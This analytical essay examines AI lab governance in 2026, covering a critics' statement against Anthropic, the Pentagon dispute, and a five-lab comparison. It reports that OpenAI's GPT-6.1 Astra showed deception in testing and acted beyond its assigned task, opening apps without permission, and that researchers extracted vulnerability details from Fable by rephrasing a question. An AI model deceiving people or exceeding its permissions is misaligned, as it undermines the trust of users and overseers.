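On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

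The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on contracts. Some work for companies with competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

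The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI. The charge of racing has good support in the prospectus, where Anthropic both warns of the danger and presents self-improvement as necessary to its business. The February revision supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the revision in full and its executives defended it in the press.

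Anthropic had already addressed the pledges in February. It argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, and said it had not abandoned its safety mission. The signers and the company agree on most of the facts about the pledge but disagree about whether a lab that believes AI is so dangerous should try to build it first.

In their statement, the critics accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, but they do not claim that investors made the company change its policy. If the critics are right, the people who hold the votes are at fault, and shielding them further from investors would not fix the problem.

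### Mythos and a warning from Amazon

Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, a model that could help attackers as well as defenders. Trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of version 5.2, organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Everyone else can use Fable, which has the same underlying model but has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

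The trustees' encouragement is a rare sign of the Trust affecting a decision about a model. But they gave advice and did not use their votes, and Anthropic's managers may have wanted to restrict Mythos anyway. It is also unclear how much revenue Anthropic loses, because it can sell Fable to most of the customers it turns away. A company that sold attackers a powerful hacking tool would also risk lawsuits and new regulation, so a purely commercial lab might have imposed similar limits.

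No evidence has emerged that investors wanted a wider release, and Amazon reportedly worried that Fable's safeguards were too weak. Fortune (2026) describes media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. They took their findings to the White House, and an export control followed. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic first.

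Amazon may have acted out of alarm at what its researchers found, though some analysts suspect a commercial motive, because Amazon also sells rival models through its cloud service. Either way, if the reports are right, Amazon helped bring about a government restriction on Anthropic's model despite having no votes. Anthropic's voting waiver could not prevent this influence, which in this case led to tighter limits on the model.

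### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had a clearer cost. The government had given Anthropic a defense contract in 2025 and wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The government retaliated in February 2026. Besides Trump's order to federal agencies, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had punished it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

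The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the designation could cost far more. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation even if it won in court.

Anthropic kept to its limits under heavy pressure, but the pressure came from a customer that was also the government. Shareholders had an obvious financial reason to prefer a compromise. Anthropic's refusal would be much better evidence for voting waivers if shareholders had demanded a compromise and the board had been able to ignore them only because they lacked votes. Despite the dispute, investors paid more than the planned price range for Anthropic's shares in November.

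Google's founders were at least as protected from shareholders as Anthropic's leaders when Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. This protection let each company's leaders follow their own judgment about military work, and they reached different conclusions. Anthropic's decision is therefore better evidence of its leaders' values than of its share structure's effect.

Anthropic could consistently withdraw its pause promise and refuse the Pentagon's terms, because its reasoning about rivals applies differently to each. Pausing alone may accomplish nothing if another lab builds an equally dangerous model. But a lab that refuses to take part in surveillance at least avoids doing the harm itself, even if the government buys the service from someone else.

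### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that in testing the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

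OpenAI gave up a valuable product, at least for a time, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month and two other models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

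The defects were also a commercial problem, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts does not want the agent to lie or to open applications without permission. OpenAI might have lost more from releasing an unreliable agent than from waiting, in which case investors who cared only about profit would have approved of the delay. A model that worked perfectly for its customers but was dangerous to the public would be a much harder test of OpenAI's safety commitments.

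It is not clear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman normally has the final say on releases, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt one. If the committee stopped the model, the case would be strong evidence that a body chosen without investors' votes can block a product. If Jain's team recommended shelving it and Altman agreed, the case is evidence of a working internal process, which a company with ordinary shareholders could also have.

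Even then, the committee might have had an indirect effect, because managers who know that an outside body can halt a release may prefer to stop a doubtful model themselves. But these managers may also have been worried about regulators, lawsuits or another embarrassing incident like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

### Five labs and no comparison group

All five of the leading American labs have weakened a commitment or a safeguard, and all five have also shown some restraint.

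| Lab | Who holds control | Commitment or safeguard weakened | Example of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven directors; founders have about 60% of general votes | Promise to pause regardless of rivals, 2026 | Refused the Pentagon's terms, 2026 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Mission ahead of profit in all decisions, narrowed in 2025 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
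| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where two founders have about 52% of votes | Ban on weapons work, 2025 | Let a military drone contract lapse after staff protests, 2018 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | Limits on chatbots, reportedly loosened by 2025 | Agreed to limits for teenagers to settle states' claims, 2026 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, with about 82% of SpaceX's votes | Public benefit status, given up by 2024 | Stopped Grok editing images of real people after governments intervened, 2026 |

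The last column gives some evidence in favor of trusts and foundations. In these examples, staff, courts or governments pushed Google, Meta and xAI to show restraint, while Anthropic and OpenAI acted without an outside order. But with only one example per lab, different examples could change the pattern.

Independent safety indexes, which grade labs on their policies and practices, could add detail but would not solve this problem. If control made no difference and every ranking of the five labs were equally likely, Anthropic and OpenAI would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two labs out of five. Indexes also have to rely partly on what labs publish, so a lab may score well for a detailed policy that it later changes.

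Ordinary outside shareholders don't control any of the five labs. To test whether insulation helps, researchers would need to compare these labs with similar ones whose investors can replace the board, but no leading American lab fits that description. Comparing the five with each other can at most suggest which kind of insulated controller behaves better. Even that comparison is unreliable, because founders who worry about safety are more likely both to create a trust and to run careful tests, so the trust may reflect their caution without adding to it.

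Anthropic's founders also received Class F only in November 2026. They had already withdrawn the pause promise and refused the Pentagon's terms, while the company was still private and had no daily share price. Neither decision tests how they will treat a safety commitment now that public investors can sell the stock but cannot vote them out.
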